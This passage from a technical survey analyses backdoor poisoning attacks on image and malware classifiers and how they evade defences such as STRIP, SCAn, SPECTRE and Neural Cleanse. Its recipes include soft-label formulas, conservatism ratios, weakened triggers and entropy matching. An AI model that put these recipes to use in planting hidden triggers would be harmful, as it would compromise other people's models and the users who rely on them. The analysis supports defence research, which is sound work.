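Weakening the entropy signature therefore did not remove latent separation. TaCT had a silhouette score of 0.29, lower than the BadNets patch, but the plain blended picture, whose payload samples come from any class, scored even lower. Qi and colleagues add that TaCT's payload samples remain visibly separate when the victim trains with ordinary data augmentation.

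On GTSRB, SCAn failed in the same way as SPECTRE and removed none of TaCT's payload samples, although Spectral Signatures found most of them. This conflicts with Tang and colleagues' near-perfect result for SCAn on the same dataset. The amount of poison may explain the difference, since payload samples made up 2% of the training set in their experiment and 0.3% in the later one. For small amounts of poison, J is roughly proportional to the number of payload samples, so it would fall to about a seventh of its value if the gap between the groups stayed the same. The two experiments also used different networks.

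SCAn's assumptions can fail in other ways. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) calls it ineffective against dynamic backdoors, whose triggers change from image to image. In Qi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, however, SCAn removed 62.9% of the payload samples from one such attack, though the attack success rate after retraining was still 46.3%.

In the most recent comparison, *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested its own method against SCAn, SPECTRE and six other detectors on twelve attacks, including TaCT. Averaged over the attacks, the method found more than 99.5% of the poisoned samples on each of three datasets. It beat all eight detectors, even though SPECTRE was given the target class and the number of poisoned samples in advance. The method reconstructs each image's latent representation as a weighted average of the representations of clean images from the same class,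 then looks for a shift shared by many of the differences between the originals and their reconstructions. In these tests, it used 30 trusted images per class.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), a group that included STRIP's lead author, posed a more serious challenge in *CASSOCK*. They agreed that SCAn catches existing source-specific attacks, so they built a new trigger from features typical of the target class, which places triggered inputs closer to genuine members of that class. SCAn's detection rate fell below 3%. However, this version also uses a modified training objective, so the result doesn't show that a data-only attacker could do the same.

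### Jigsaw Puzzle and malware classifiers

Source-specific triggers also suit attackers outside image recognition. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observed in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own. The paper's attack targets a classifier that labels Android apps as benign or malicious, and its trigger hides only one family of malware.

The classifier represents each app by 10,000 features that are either present or absent, and the trigger is a set of features that the attacker adds. To find it, the attacker alternates between improving the trigger and retraining a local copy of the classifier. The search favours triggers that make the attacker's malware family look benign while other malware still looks malicious. The attacker then adds the trigger to benign apps that make up 0.1% of the training set and submits them with their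 correct label.

Yang and colleagues measured STRIP's performance by the area under its ROC curve (AUC). STRIP treats low entropy as suspicious, so its AUC is the probability that a random triggered input has lower entropy than a random clean one. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. STRIP scored 0.801 against a conventional backdoor that hides any malware. Against Jigsaw Puzzle, it scored 0.486, 0.472 and 0.396 for three malware families.

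An AUC of 0.396 means that the triggered input has higher entropy than the clean one in about 60% of pairs, so a defender who flagged high entropy instead of low would score 0.604. A weak signal remains for that family, but a defender without triggered samples wouldn't know to reverse the rule. The other two scores differ from 0.5 by no more than the variation between runs, so they are no better than guessing.

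The test probably exaggerates how well the attack evades STRIP. It used 2,000 triggered inputs, both benign and malicious, but the three protected families contain only 48 to 210 apps each. Most of the triggered inputs must therefore have been apps that the backdoor was not designed to affect, and STRIP was unlikely to flag those. STRIP was also a weak detector here to begin with, perhaps because combining two sparse lists of features produces apps unlike any in the training data.

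The experiment doesn't settle whether latent separation survived. Activation Clustering found no clear difference between clean and poisoned models, but it also gave its highest silhouette scores to the malware class, which contained no poison. Yang and colleagues did not try SCAn or SPECTRE.

### The cost of a narrower trigger

A source-specific trigger works on fewer images than one that works on every class. TaCT's success rates of 96% to 98% count only images from the source class. Under the usual definition of ASR, which covers triggered inputs from all classes except the target, the GTSRB attack with 1% conservatism samples would score about 7% if all classes were the same size. Some defences detect a trigger more easily when it works on more images. Tang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse began to single out the target class once the trigger worked on about half of all images.

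A malware author loses little by using a trigger that hides only their own malware, since they don't need to protect anyone else's. But the attacker can't always choose how narrow the trigger is. Across ten families, Jigsaw Puzzle hid 74% to 98% of the attacker's own malware, but also 9% to 66% of everyone else's. It was least selective for a family whose features were common in other malware. For the largest family, it initially hid 74% of the attacker's apps and 12% of other malware. When Yang and colleagues adjusted the search so that it hid 91% of the attacker's apps, it also hid 42% of other malware.

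## The view that overconfidence comes from the labels: soft and partial label poisoning

A backdoor works when the target class has the highest probability. With ten classes, 11% can be enough if the other nine share the rest evenly. STRIP looks for predictions close to 100%, which is far more certainty than an attacker needs. Ali and colleagues argue that the excess certainty comes from how attackers label the poisoned examples. Attackers usually use one-hot labels, which put a probability of 1 on the target class and 0 on all the others. A soft label spreads the probability over several classes, so the network can learn to rank the target class first with less certainty.

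The loss function explains why the label has this effect. Most classifiers train by minimizing cross-entropy, and the gradient of this loss with respect to the score of class i is

pᵢ − yᵢ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is the probability in the label. For a one-hot label, the gradient for the target class is p − 1. This is negative at any confidence below 100%, so every pass over the data raises the score further. For a soft label with 0.4 on the target class, the gradient is zero at p = 0.4, and above that level training lowers the score again.

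In *CUBA*, Wu and Zhang (2025) describe the same pressure in terms of the network's raw scores. Doubling all ten scores keeps the classes in the same order but raises the top probability and lowers the loss, so training on one-hot labels keeps enlarging the scores long after the trigger has put the target class first.

### The low-confidence attack

Ali and colleagues assume a data-only attacker who typically controls less than 2% of the training data. The attacker stamps the trigger on some images as usual, but replaces the one-hot label Y_t with

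Y_d = Y_t × (εN − 1)/(N − 1) + (1 − ε)/(N − 1)

Here N is the number of classes and ε is the confidence the attacker wants. With ten classes and ε = 0.4, the factor on Y_t is 3/9 = 0.333 and the added term is 0.6/9 = 0.067. The target class gets 0.333 + 0.067 = 0.4, and each of the other nine gets 0.067. The label is one-hot when ε = 1 and uniform when ε = 0.1.

The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 with 600 payload samples and the same network that Gao and colleagues had used for STRIP. The ASR was above 90% for every ε above 0.3, but low at 0.2. Ali and colleagues attribute the failure to the weaker gradients that flat labels produce. Another likely reason is the target class's small lead over the other classes. At ε = 0.4, the target class is six times as probable as any other, which gives it a lead of 1.8 (the natural logarithm of 6) in the network's scores. At ε = 0.2, the lead is only 0.8,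 so a small error in fitting the label can make the network predict the original class.

The attack had a 99% success rate against STRIP. At low values of ε, the model's predictions on overlaid trigger images were no longer uniformly certain, so most trigger images passed the defense. A higher threshold caught more of them but also rejected more clean images.

The results against gradient shaping were mixed. This defence limits the size of each gradient during training and adds random noise, so that no small group of samples can change the network much. Ali and colleagues expected the soft-label attack to work despite the defence because soft labels produce smaller gradients. They trained a simple fully connected network with this defence on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. The soft-label attack reached an ASR of 63%, compared with 10% to 20% for one-hot labels, though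 the rate fluctuated from one pass to the next. On a convolutional network, one-hot labels did better because the noise masked the smaller gradients of the soft labels. At the highest noise level, the defence stopped the attack with 1% poison but not with 3%, when the ASR was 85.9%. The two highest noise levels also reduced clean accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Soft labels did not hide the trigger from Februus, because the trigger still decided the prediction. Februus is a defence that finds the part of an image that most influences the prediction, cuts it out and fills the gap with a generative network. To get past it, Ali and colleagues had to add a second trigger, with its own target class, that takes effect when Februus removes the dominant one. This version reached an ASR of 91.2%.

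They also tried a detector that feeds optimized test patterns to a suspect model and classifies it from its outputs. With ten patterns, it detected both models poisoned with one-hot labels but only one of the eight poisoned with soft labels. Ten models are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably.

### A defence that doesn't use confidence

Ali and colleagues paired the attack with a defence, HaS-Nets, short for "heal and select". The defender needs a set of trusted images, called the healing set, and repeats four steps:

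1. The network trains for one pass on the suspect data, and the defender records its loss on every sample, l₁.
2. The network trains on the healing set alone, and the defender records the losses again, l₂.
3. The defender computes l₂ − l₁ for each sample and averages it with the values from earlier rounds. The loss on a clean sample should fall, because the healing set teaches the same task. The loss on a payload sample tends to rise, because clean training weakens the backdoor.
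4. Samples with a below-average value go into the next round of training. The defender permanently deletes those with a value above m + 0.4(M − m), where m is the average and M is the maximum. Samples in between sit out the round.

In tests on images, text and audio, HaS-Nets cut the ASR from above 90% to below 15%. The value of ε made no significant difference on Fashion-MNIST, which is consistent with the design, since the defence measures how clean training affects a sample rather than how certain the prediction is. In an extreme test, Ali and colleagues stamped the trigger on every CIFAR-10 training image and labelled them all as horses. HaS-Nets kept 4,876 of the 50,000 images, and a clean model classified 91.9% of those as horses.

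The defence lowers clean accuracy slightly, but its main drawback is that it needs a large healing set. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, this set was 16% of the training data, or about 8,000 trusted images. SCAn, the cluster test from the previous section, worked with 0.3%.

### Which pipelines accept soft labels

The low-confidence attack requires a victim who accepts probabilities as labels, but most annotated datasets give each image a single class. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) distinguishes two common cases in which outsiders supply the labels. In crowdsourcing, annotators choose one of the classes, so an attacker among them can submit only hard labels. In knowledge distillation, a user trains a student model on a teacher model's output probabilities (soft labels), and an attacker who publishes the teacher can choose those probabilities.

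In distillation, however, the user supplies the images. The low-confidence attack needs the trigger to appear in the training images, so an attacker who controls only the teacher can't carry it out. An ordinary backdoored teacher doesn't pass on its backdoor either, because the student's images never contain the trigger and the teacher labels them normally. When Jha and colleagues distilled a backdoored teacher with an ASR of 99.9%, the student's ASR was 0.20%.

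Their own attack, FLIP, implants a backdoor through the labels alone:

1. The attacker trains a model on ordinary poisoned data and saves its weights at intervals.
2. The attacker searches for soft labels on the clean images that would change the weights in the same way as the poisoned data did.
3. For crowdsourced data, the attacker turns these into hard labels. Each image gets a score, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The attacker changes the labels of the top-scoring images to the wrong class in question.

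A model trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels (2%) changed classified 99.4% of triggered trucks as deer, although it had never seen the trigger in training. Soft FLIP, the version for distillation, skips the third step and mixes the soft labels with the true ones to protect clean accuracy. It achieved a better trade-off between ASR and clean accuracy than the hard labels. It shows that soft labels can be a practical way for an attacker to plant a backdoor in the student, though it isn't designed to lower the student's confidence.

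Jha and colleagues recommend defences such as SPECTRE to people who distil shared models. A defence that cleans only the target class would miss part of the poison in the hard-label version. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) found that only 1,209 of the 1,500 labels changed in one attack were set to the target class.

### Partial relabelling with ordinary labels

*Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), also indexed as *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors*, gets a similar effect from hard labels. An attacker could teach a network a probability of 60% by including the same triggered image ten times, six with the target label and four with the correct one. Peng and colleagues do this across different images, stamping the trigger on each selected image and changing its label to the target class with probability p. The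 triggered images that keep their correct label are conservatism samples, which the next section covers.

The right value of p depends on the image. Let a be the probability that a clean model gives to the target class. If the image counts as a member of the target class with probability a, and otherwise gets the target label with probability p, the expected probability of the target label is

b = a + (1 − a)p

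Suppose the attacker wants b = 0.6. An image that looks nothing like the target class has a = 0, so p = 0.6. An image on the border of the target class may have a = 0.5, so p = (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2. Peng and colleagues set b to 0.1 above the clean model's highest probability for the image, capped at 0.6. To estimate these probabilities, the attacker has to train a clean model on clean data, which the weakest data-only attacker could not do.

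One such trigger may be too weak, so they stack several. If k triggers have the same p and appear together on an image, the expected probability becomes

a + (1 − a)[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

With a = 0 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 0.60 for one trigger, 0.84 for two and 0.97 for four. The attacker can therefore choose the confidence for each input by adding more or fewer triggers. The formula describes the labels, though, not what a network will learn. Each trigger independently poisons 1% of the training data, so hardly any training image carries all four, and the network has to extrapolate to the combination. In the experiments, the probability of the target class generally rose with each added trigger, from about 50% with one, compared with close to 100% for the ordinary attack.

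Peng and colleagues used three kinds of trigger: a checkerboard patch, a faint wave pattern over the whole image, and a slight warping of the image. With all four triggers active, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 94.3% and 100%. The table shows how many triggered inputs passed STRIP at a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%, before and after partial relabelling. CelebA is a face dataset.

| Dataset | Patch | Wave pattern | Warping |
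|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0% → 99.6% | 0.0% → 100% | 1.8% → 100% |
| GTSRB | 0.2% → 98.85% | 82.5% → 100% | 68.0% → 100% |
| CelebA | 0.0% → 98.8% | 19.5% → 99.95% | 27.75% → 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% → 100% | 100% → 98.7% | 97.0% → 99.7% |

The patch results on MNIST, GTSRB and CelebA are the clearest evidence, because STRIP caught almost every triggered input before the relabelling. The CIFAR-10 results don't help, because STRIP missed nearly all triggered inputs even with ordinary labels. Gao and colleagues had measured a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0% on the same dataset, and Peng and colleagues had not expected the failure. They attribute it to quite a few clean images also having very low entropy, so that a threshold that rejected only 1% of clean images was too low to catch the triggered ones. The average entropy of the triggered inputs was still well below that of the clean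 ones.

Peng and colleagues state that they measured the ASR with all four triggers active, but they don't state how many were active in the STRIP test. The number matters because the expected confidence is 60% with one trigger and 97% with four. If they ran STRIP with fewer triggers, the high ASR and the high FAR come from different attacks. An attacker might still get both at once, since the ASR was usually acceptable with two triggers, but the published figures don't establish this.

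### Hiding a trigger from reconstruction

Neural Cleanse and similar defences reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that minimizes the sum of a classification loss L and a penalty R. L is small when the pattern makes the model assign images to a given class with high confidence, and R is large when the pattern is large or conspicuous. In a backdoored model, the real trigger makes both terms small, so the search finds it.

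Partial relabelling made Neural Cleanse less reliable but didn't defeat it. The defence computes an anomaly index for each model and flags models that score above 2. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, the index for the patch trigger on GTSRB fell from 5.94 to 3.83. The index also stayed above 2 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *LSP Framework*, worked out how far an attacker has to lower the confidence. The search overlooks the real trigger if the trigger's total is at least as large as the smallest total that the search would find in a clean model:

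L(trigger) ≥ R(clean) − R(trigger) + L(clean)

A small trigger has a much lower size penalty than any pattern that works on a clean model. Lower confidence raises the classification loss and can cancel this advantage. In Neural Cleanse, the loss is −ln p, where p is the confidence, and the penalty is a weight λ multiplied by the size of the pattern. The loss in the clean model is close to zero, so the condition is roughly

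−ln p ≥ λ(size in clean model − size of trigger)

In one experiment, the sizes were 50.06 and 14.28. With λ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.0358, so any confidence below 96.5% should hide the trigger. With λ = 0.01, Li and colleagues calculated a value of 0.3449, which lowers the limit to 70.8%. In their tests, the reconstructed patterns did little to activate the backdoor at confidences up to about 94% with λ = 0.001 and 79% with λ = 0.01. An attacker can therefore hide from this search while keeping the confidence fairly high, but raising λ forces the attacker to lower it.

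To set the confidence, Li and colleagues give the target class a score of r, which they call the attack rate, and every other class a score of 1. They convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

eʳ / (eʳ + (N − 1)e)

With ten classes and r = 2, the target class gets 23.2% and each other class 8.5%. The table shows the target probability from this formula in four of their experiments, and how often each defence correctly distinguished backdoored models from clean ones. Random guessing would be correct about 50% of the time. ABS and ExRay are more elaborate reconstruction methods.

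| Trigger | Dataset | Classes | Target probability | Neural Cleanse | ABS | ExRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 57.5% | 69.5% → 51.0% | 91.0% → 66.0% | 64.0% → 56.5% |
| Patch, random position and colour | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 23.2% | 73.5% → 51.0% | 65.0% → 60.5% | 80.5% → 65.5% |
| Colour shift | GTSRB | 43 | 4.2% | – | 62.0% → 56.0% | 97.0% → 56.5% |
| Blended picture | Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 1.3% | – | 88.0% → 55.5% | 74.0% → 53.5% |

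The sizes of the patterns that Neural Cleanse found explain its results. For a backdoor with the patch trigger and one-hot labels, the target class's pattern had an average size of 8 to 10, compared with 26 to 72 for the same classes in clean models. With soft labels, the average was 22 to 66, close to the clean range. But Neural Cleanse was a weak detector here even with one-hot labels, so its drop to chance level is less impressive than ExRay's drop on GTSRB.

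The ASR fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Even at a target probability of 23.2%, the CIFAR-10 attack reached 99.9%, whereas Ali and colleagues' low-confidence attack failed at 20%. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in that experiment and Ali and colleagues poisoned 1.2%, so the failure may come from too little poison rather than a fixed lower limit on confidence. Li and colleagues assume the attacker controls training, but they change only the labels. A data-only attacker could do the same if the victim accepted soft labels and such high poison rates.

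The condition also suggests that the defences could be repaired by having their search require only that the target class rank first. Without a reward for extra confidence, the search would not penalize a low-confidence trigger. Li and colleagues did not test such a defence.

### Evening out the scores in CUBA

Wu and Zhang go further and remove the single target class. Their backdoor, CUBA, sends triggered images to a random wrong class, either from all the classes or from a small set that the attacker chooses. The attacker controls the training and uses two changes to the loss on triggered images:

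- **Logit normalization.** The loss divides the network's raw scores (logits) by the length of the score vector. The network can then no longer reduce the loss by making all its scores larger.
- **Flipped labels.** The label puts 0 on the correct class and 1 on every other class, so the loss is lowest when the wrong classes are equally likely.

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the entropy of triggered inputs under STRIP's overlay overlapped with or exceeded that of clean inputs. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.8%, but Wu and Zhang count any wrong class as a success, so this isn't comparable with the success rate of a targeted attack.

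For comparison, Wu and Zhang tested an earlier untargeted attack that changed only the loss function, to push triggered images away from their correct class, and did nothing about overconfidence. Of 1,000 triggered images of cars, the model put 890 in the same wrong class. Training produced one confident answer even though the attacker hadn't asked for one. This suggests that the label isn't the only source of overconfidence, since the ordinary loss also tends to lead to a single simple solution.

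### Whether the labels are the whole cause

Peng et al. and Li et al. kept the same kinds of trigger, changed the labels, and saw the confidence fall with little loss of ASR. Their experiments are good evidence that labels can control a backdoor's confidence. The claim that one-hot labels always produce overconfidence is harder to defend.

*Checkerboard* (2026) describes an attack that leaves every label correct and one-hot. The paper tested it against IBD-PSC, a defence that amplifies some of the network's internal parameters step by step and flags an input if the network's confidence stays high. On CIFAR-10, the defence flagged 2.7% of the triggered inputs and 5.15% of the clean ones, because confidence changed in much the same way for both. This is probably because the poisoned images really do belong to the target class, so the network can learn the label from their own features and relies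 less on the trigger. A backdoor's confidence may therefore depend on how much the network needs the trigger to predict the label, as well as on the probability specified in the label.

Attackers can also weaken the signature by making the trigger less reliable. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) retrain a finished backdoored model on triggered images with their correct labels. This weakens STRIP's signal but also lowers the attack success rate (ASR), whereas soft labels are meant to lower only the model's certainty and keep the ASR.

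### Low confidence is not normal confidence

STRIP flags only inputs with unusually low entropy. An attacker trying to evade it can raise the entropy without limit, because none of the tests above penalizes entropy that is too high. A defender could add a second threshold to flag inputs with unusually high entropy as well.

The simplest version of this two-sided check looks at the model's confidence on the original image, without any overlay. A good classifier is nearly certain about most clean images, so a prediction at 40% stands out. The blended-picture attack on Tiny ImageNet would stand out even more, because a model that reproduces its label gives 1.3% to the target class and 0.5% to each of the other 199. An attacker also gains little if the system rejects uncertain predictions or passes them to a person. Chen, Liu and colleagues' stricter definition of ASR requires a minimum confidence,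 so these attacks could fail outright under it.

The drawback is more false alarms, because some clean images are ambiguous. The check should work best on an easy task such as MNIST. It would probably be much weaker on CelebA, where the models of Peng and colleagues classified only about 79% of clean images correctly.

A defender can also add an upper entropy threshold to STRIP. For Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with the small trigger, a threshold that rejects 1% of clean inputs would be 2.33 standard deviations above the clean average, at 0.97 + 2.33 × 0.30 = 1.67 bits. If the model's output for a triggered input still matches the 0.4 label under the overlay, its entropy is 2.87 bits, well above the threshold.

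Partial relabelling produces a less extreme distribution. An image that gets 60% for the target class and 40% for its original class has an entropy of 0.97 bits, equal to the average for clean inputs in that CIFAR-10 model. But on MNIST, the average was 0.196 bits for the model with the corner square, and the upper threshold would be about 0.37. The same attack could therefore look normal on one dataset and abnormal on another. The STRIP results of Peng and colleagues contain a hint of this. In several cases, 100% of triggered inputs passed at an FRR of 1%. If triggered and clean inputs had the same entropies, 99% would pass, so very low entropy may have been rarer among triggered inputs than among clean ones.

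Low confidence also limits how well the attack can hide in latent space. At ε = 0.4, Ali and colleagues could no longer tell poisoned inputs from clean ones in their three-neuron plots. But if the model assigns the target class 99% confidence for genuine members and 40% for triggered inputs, their latent representations can't be the same. The difference between the representations may be small, and Ali and colleagues did not run a clustering defence to measure it.

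To look normal in every respect, a triggered input has to produce a nearly certain prediction on its own and a moderately uncertain one under the overlay. A single soft label can't produce both if the trigger survives the overlay, because the label sets roughly the same confidence for the original image and the blends.

To try to meet both conditions, Gao and colleagues poisoned 600 CIFAR-10 images in the usual way, blended each with ten clean images and gave the blends random labels. The ASR was 99.95%, and the entropies of triggered and clean inputs became similar. But the entropy of clean inputs was now always above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, which a defender can detect using only clean images. With the same trigger but without the randomly labelled blends, it had averaged 1.11 bits. The network had probably learned that any blended image has an unpredictable label, with or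 without the trigger.

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* rejected that method for this reason and tested the difference between raising the entropy and matching it. The attacker in this case changes the weights of a running model. While computing the new weights, the attacker adds two penalties to the loss:

R₁ = (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀ and R₂ = (σ − σ₀)²/σ₀

Here μ and σ are the average and spread of the entropies under the overlay, and μ₀ and σ₀ are their values before the attack. The penalties grow when the entropy is either too low or too high. On MNIST, they made the entropy distributions for clean and triggered inputs nearly identical to each other and to the original one. The ASR fell from 99.97% to 95.16%, and clean accuracy fell from 99.12% to 97.36%, so the error rate on clean digits tripled. This is the most direct evidence that an attacker can pass a two-sided version of STRIP,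 though it covers only one easy dataset and an attacker who can edit the model.

Matching appears harder in some other settings. *EntropyScan* (2026) detects backdoors in models that process both images and text by using the entropy of the model's attention, which measures how widely that attention is spread over an image. When the attacker added a penalty to match a clean model's attention entropy, detection became less accurate, but the attack success rate also fell from 80.9%. *CLIBE* (2024), a detector for text classifiers, was tested against an attacker who made the model's confidence vary across triggered texts instead of lowering it on all of them. It still caught more than 90% of the backdoored models whose triggers were based on a text's style or its perplexity, a measure of how predictable the wording is.

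## The view that poisoned data alone can suppress separation: conservatism samples and adaptive blending

Most attacks designed to hide triggered inputs in latent space rely on the attacker controlling the training. TaCT alters only the data, but SCAn and SPECTRE still found its payload samples on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues asked whether a data-only attacker could do better against a victim who trains a model from scratch with ordinary training methods. They built two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, as counterexamples to the assumption that payload samples always form a separate group.

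The design is based on the two explanations for separation given earlier, a dominant trigger and a learned shortcut. The attacker has to penalize the network for letting the trigger dominate and make the shortcut fail.

### The conservatism ratio

The attacker stamps the trigger on images drawn at random from all classes and divides them into payload and conservatism samples. The conservatism ratio η is the probability that a stamped image keeps its correct label:

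label = target class with probability 1 − η, correct class with probability η

In a conventional attack, η = 0. With η = 0.5, an attacker who wants 150 payload samples also adds about 150 conservatism samples. With η = 2/3, that number rises to 300.

Suppose the target class is 7, η = 0.5, and the network bases its prediction on the trigger alone. If it gives every triggered image a 99% probability of being a 7 and leaves 1% for the correct class, its cross-entropy loss is 0.01 on each payload sample and 4.6 on each conservatism sample, an average of 2.3. If it gives each of the two classes 50%, the average is 0.69. A network that can't distinguish the two groups of samples therefore minimizes its loss by splitting the probability evenly, and training no longer favors an ever stronger response to the trigger.

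To get the loss below 0.69, the network has to distinguish payload samples from the other triggered images. The class of the image doesn't help, because about half of the triggered 8s are labeled 7 and the rest are labeled 8. Qi and colleagues argue that the network can fit this random boundary only by combining the trigger with other features of each image. The latent representation of a payload sample should then be a more balanced mixture of the trigger and those other features.

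This argument explains why the trigger should stop dominating, but it doesn't prove that payload samples end up among the genuine sevens. A balanced mixture of a trigger and an 8 could instead lie somewhere between the two classes. A large network might also memorize the individual images, and then its representations need not mix meaningfully. The case for the attack therefore depends on the experiments.

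TaCT and Peng and colleagues' partial relabelling also leave some triggered images correctly labelled, but only Qi and colleagues use the same ratio for every image and every class.

### Weaker triggers in training, stronger ones at test time

Conservatism samples also weaken the attack, because the network learns from them that a triggered image often belongs to its original class. To compensate, the attacker uses a weak version of the trigger in the training data and the full version at test time. Chen and colleagues had done the same in 2017 to make poisoned images harder for people to notice.

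A simplified model shows why this helps. Suppose the network's preference for the target class over the original class, measured in log-odds, is

ks − c

where s is the strength of the trigger, k is the weight the network gives it, and c is the evidence for the original class. With η = 0.5, a network that can't tell payload from conservatism samples learns a preference of zero at the training strength. If that strength is s = 1, then k = c. An attacker who uses the same trigger at test time gets a 50% probability for the target class. If the test trigger is 2.67 times as strong and c = 3, the preference rises to 3 × 2.67 − 3 = 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%.

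The attacker also varies the partial trigger from one training image to the next. A pattern shared by every payload sample could make the samples cluster in latent space, so varying it should scatter them more widely.

### Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch

Adaptive-Blend modifies the ordinary blended-picture attack, Blend, which had the lowest silhouette score of the six conventional attacks. It mixes a trigger picture T into an image x:

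x̃ = (1 − α)x + αT

The attacker cuts the picture into a 4 × 4 grid and blends a random half of the 16 pieces into each training image at an opacity of α = 0.15. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight pieces, so few images share the same partial trigger. At test time, the attacker uses the whole picture at α = 0.20. If strength is opacity multiplied by the number of pieces, the test trigger is 2.67 times as strong as the training trigger, which is the figure used in the example above.

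Adaptive-Patch uses four different patches. Patches usually cause more separation than blended pictures, so this attack has a higher conservatism ratio.

| | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatism ratio | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Payload samples | 150 | 150 |
| Conservatism samples | 150 | 300 |
| Trigger in training | 8 of 16 picture pieces, 15% opacity | one of four patches, 20% to 50% opacity |
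| Trigger at test time | whole picture, 20% opacity | two patches, fully opaque |

### Results on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ran the same four clustering defences they had tested against conventional attacks. Without a defence, the ASR was 76.5% for Adaptive-Blend and 97.5% for Adaptive-Patch. Clean accuracy was 91.6% and 91.5%, compared with 92.0% for a model trained on clean data.

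| Defence | Adaptive-Blend: payload removed | Adaptive-Blend: ASR after retraining | Adaptive-Patch: payload removed | Adaptive-Patch: ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 13.3% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 78.2% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

The silhouette scores were 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch. The lowest score for a conventional attack was 0.26.

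SPECTRE caught 6.9% of the payload samples, which is close to chance. In these experiments it removed 225 images from one class, 1.5 times the number of payload samples. Picking 225 images at random from the target class would catch about 4% of the payload. Against the six conventional attacks, the same procedure caught at least 96.4%.

Qi and colleagues again reported whichever result was better for the defence, with or without data augmentation. This makes the defences' failure here more convincing, since they failed under both conditions.

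Two details of the comparison could favour the new attacks. Adaptive-Blend adds 300 triggered images to the training set, whereas the conventional attacks add 150. But when the researchers gave five of those attacks 300 payload samples, SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of them. Adaptive-Patch also uses different patches from the BadNets attack. To test whether the patches explain the result, the researchers used the same four patches for poisoning and testing without conservatism samples. This version had an ASR of 100.0%, and SPECTRE removed 94.7% of its payload.

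### Which part does the work

The researchers also ran Adaptive-Blend without conservatism samples, and with conservatism samples but the same full trigger in training and at test time. Together with plain Blend and the full Adaptive-Blend attack, these runs cover all four combinations.

| Conservatism samples | Weakened, varied triggers | ASR | Payload removed by SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
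| No | No | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| No | Yes | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Yes | No | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Conservatism samples account for most of the hiding. On their own, they cut SPECTRE's removal rate from 96.4% to 28.0%, but they also cut the ASR from 89.0% to 52.1%. The latter figure is close to the 50% that the simplified model predicts when the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time, although one match could be chance.

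The weakened, varied triggers hide the backdoor less well on their own. They don't raise the ASR without conservatism samples, but when combined with those samples, they recover about two thirds of the lost ASR. An attacker therefore needs both for a backdoor that works and survives SPECTRE. The experiment removed weakening and variation together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

Using less poison is not enough to evade detection. With only 50 payload samples, plain Blend had an ASR of 69.7%, but SPECTRE removed 84.0% of those samples and reduced the ASR to 8.7%. The new attacks also require keeping the amount of poison moderate, because they become easier to detect as the number of triggered images grows.

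It also matters which images keep their correct label. Qi and colleagues gave TaCT the four patches of Adaptive-Patch and two conservatism samples for each payload sample, but kept TaCT's rule that only one source class responds to the trigger. SPECTRE still removed 99.3% of the 150 payload samples. The network can fit all of TaCT's labels by learning one extra category, "source class with trigger", and that category can form its own cluster. When the triggered images that keep their correct label are chosen at random from all classes, no such simple rule fits the labels, which probably explains the difference.

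Conservatism samples also work with another kind of trigger. M-Way, an attack from research on models trained by many participants, divides its trigger into separate pixels. Without conservatism samples, SPECTRE removed 64.0% of M-Way's payload samples and reduced the ASR from 87.7% to 2.4%. With them, the initial ASR was lower, at 73.8%, but SPECTRE removed only 10.0% of the payload samples and left an ASR of 62.5%.

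### How far the counter-example reaches

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch show that a backdoor can work without producing a separation that these defences can find. They refute the claim in the abstract of *SPECTRE* that the defence removes the backdoor whenever the attack succeeds, at least if that claim extends beyond the attacks tested in the paper. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024), which proposes a different way to identify poisoned data, also treats Adaptive-Blend as an attack that violates the separability assumption.

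The result also holds on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. SPECTRE removed all the payload samples of plain Blend and of an ordinary patch attack, but none from either adaptive attack. The ASR was 60.8% for Adaptive-Blend and 85.7% for Adaptive-Patch. However, the attacker had to use more visible triggers. Adaptive-Blend needed a picture of random noise as its trigger. Adaptive-Patch needed fully opaque patches during training, and its payload samples had to make up 1% of the data.

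Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed for VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2, two common image networks with larger latent spaces than ResNet-20. SPECTRE removed none of either attack's payload samples on either network. Spectral Signatures, the older method, removed 59.3% of Adaptive-Blend's payload and 53.3% of Adaptive-Patch's on VGG-16, but about 3% on MobileNet-V2. There are no matching results for conventional attacks on these networks, so part of SPECTRE's failure may come from the networks rather than the attacks.

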